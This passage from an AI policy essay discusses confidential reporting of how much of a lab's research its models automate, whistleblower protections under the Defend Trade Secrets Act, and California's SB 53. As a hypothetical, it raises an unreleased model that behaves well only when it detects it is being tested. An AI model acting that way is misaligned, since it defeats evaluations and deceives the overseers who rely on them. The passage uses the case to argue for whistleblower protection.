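I think Toner is right about most of the list, but a test result can show rivals that something is possible. If a lab had to report that its models now do half of its research, rivals would learn that automating research works and is worth paying for, though not how to do it. Governments have an unusually strong reason to want that figure, because Toner and many AI researchers fear that AI that speeds up AI research could lead to a runaway acceleration. Reporting the figure to the government in confidence would reveal less to rivals than publishing it.

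Some companies and officials argue more broadly that oversight would make America lose its lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* responds that such leads don't last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. It argues that an advantage lasting months isn't worth permanently giving up safety rules.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects whistleblowers who reveal a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do it to report a suspected violation of the law. Suppose an engineer finds that an unreleased model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. This may be very dangerous but legal, and the engineer can't explain it without describing confidential work. Toner told senators that existing laws leave most AI whistleblowers unprotected for this reason, and asked them to pass the AI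 Whistleblower Protection Act.

California's SB 53 fills part of the gap by protecting employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. Developers may not punish them for warning the authorities that such a risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. An engineer who came across the danger while doing other work might not be protected.
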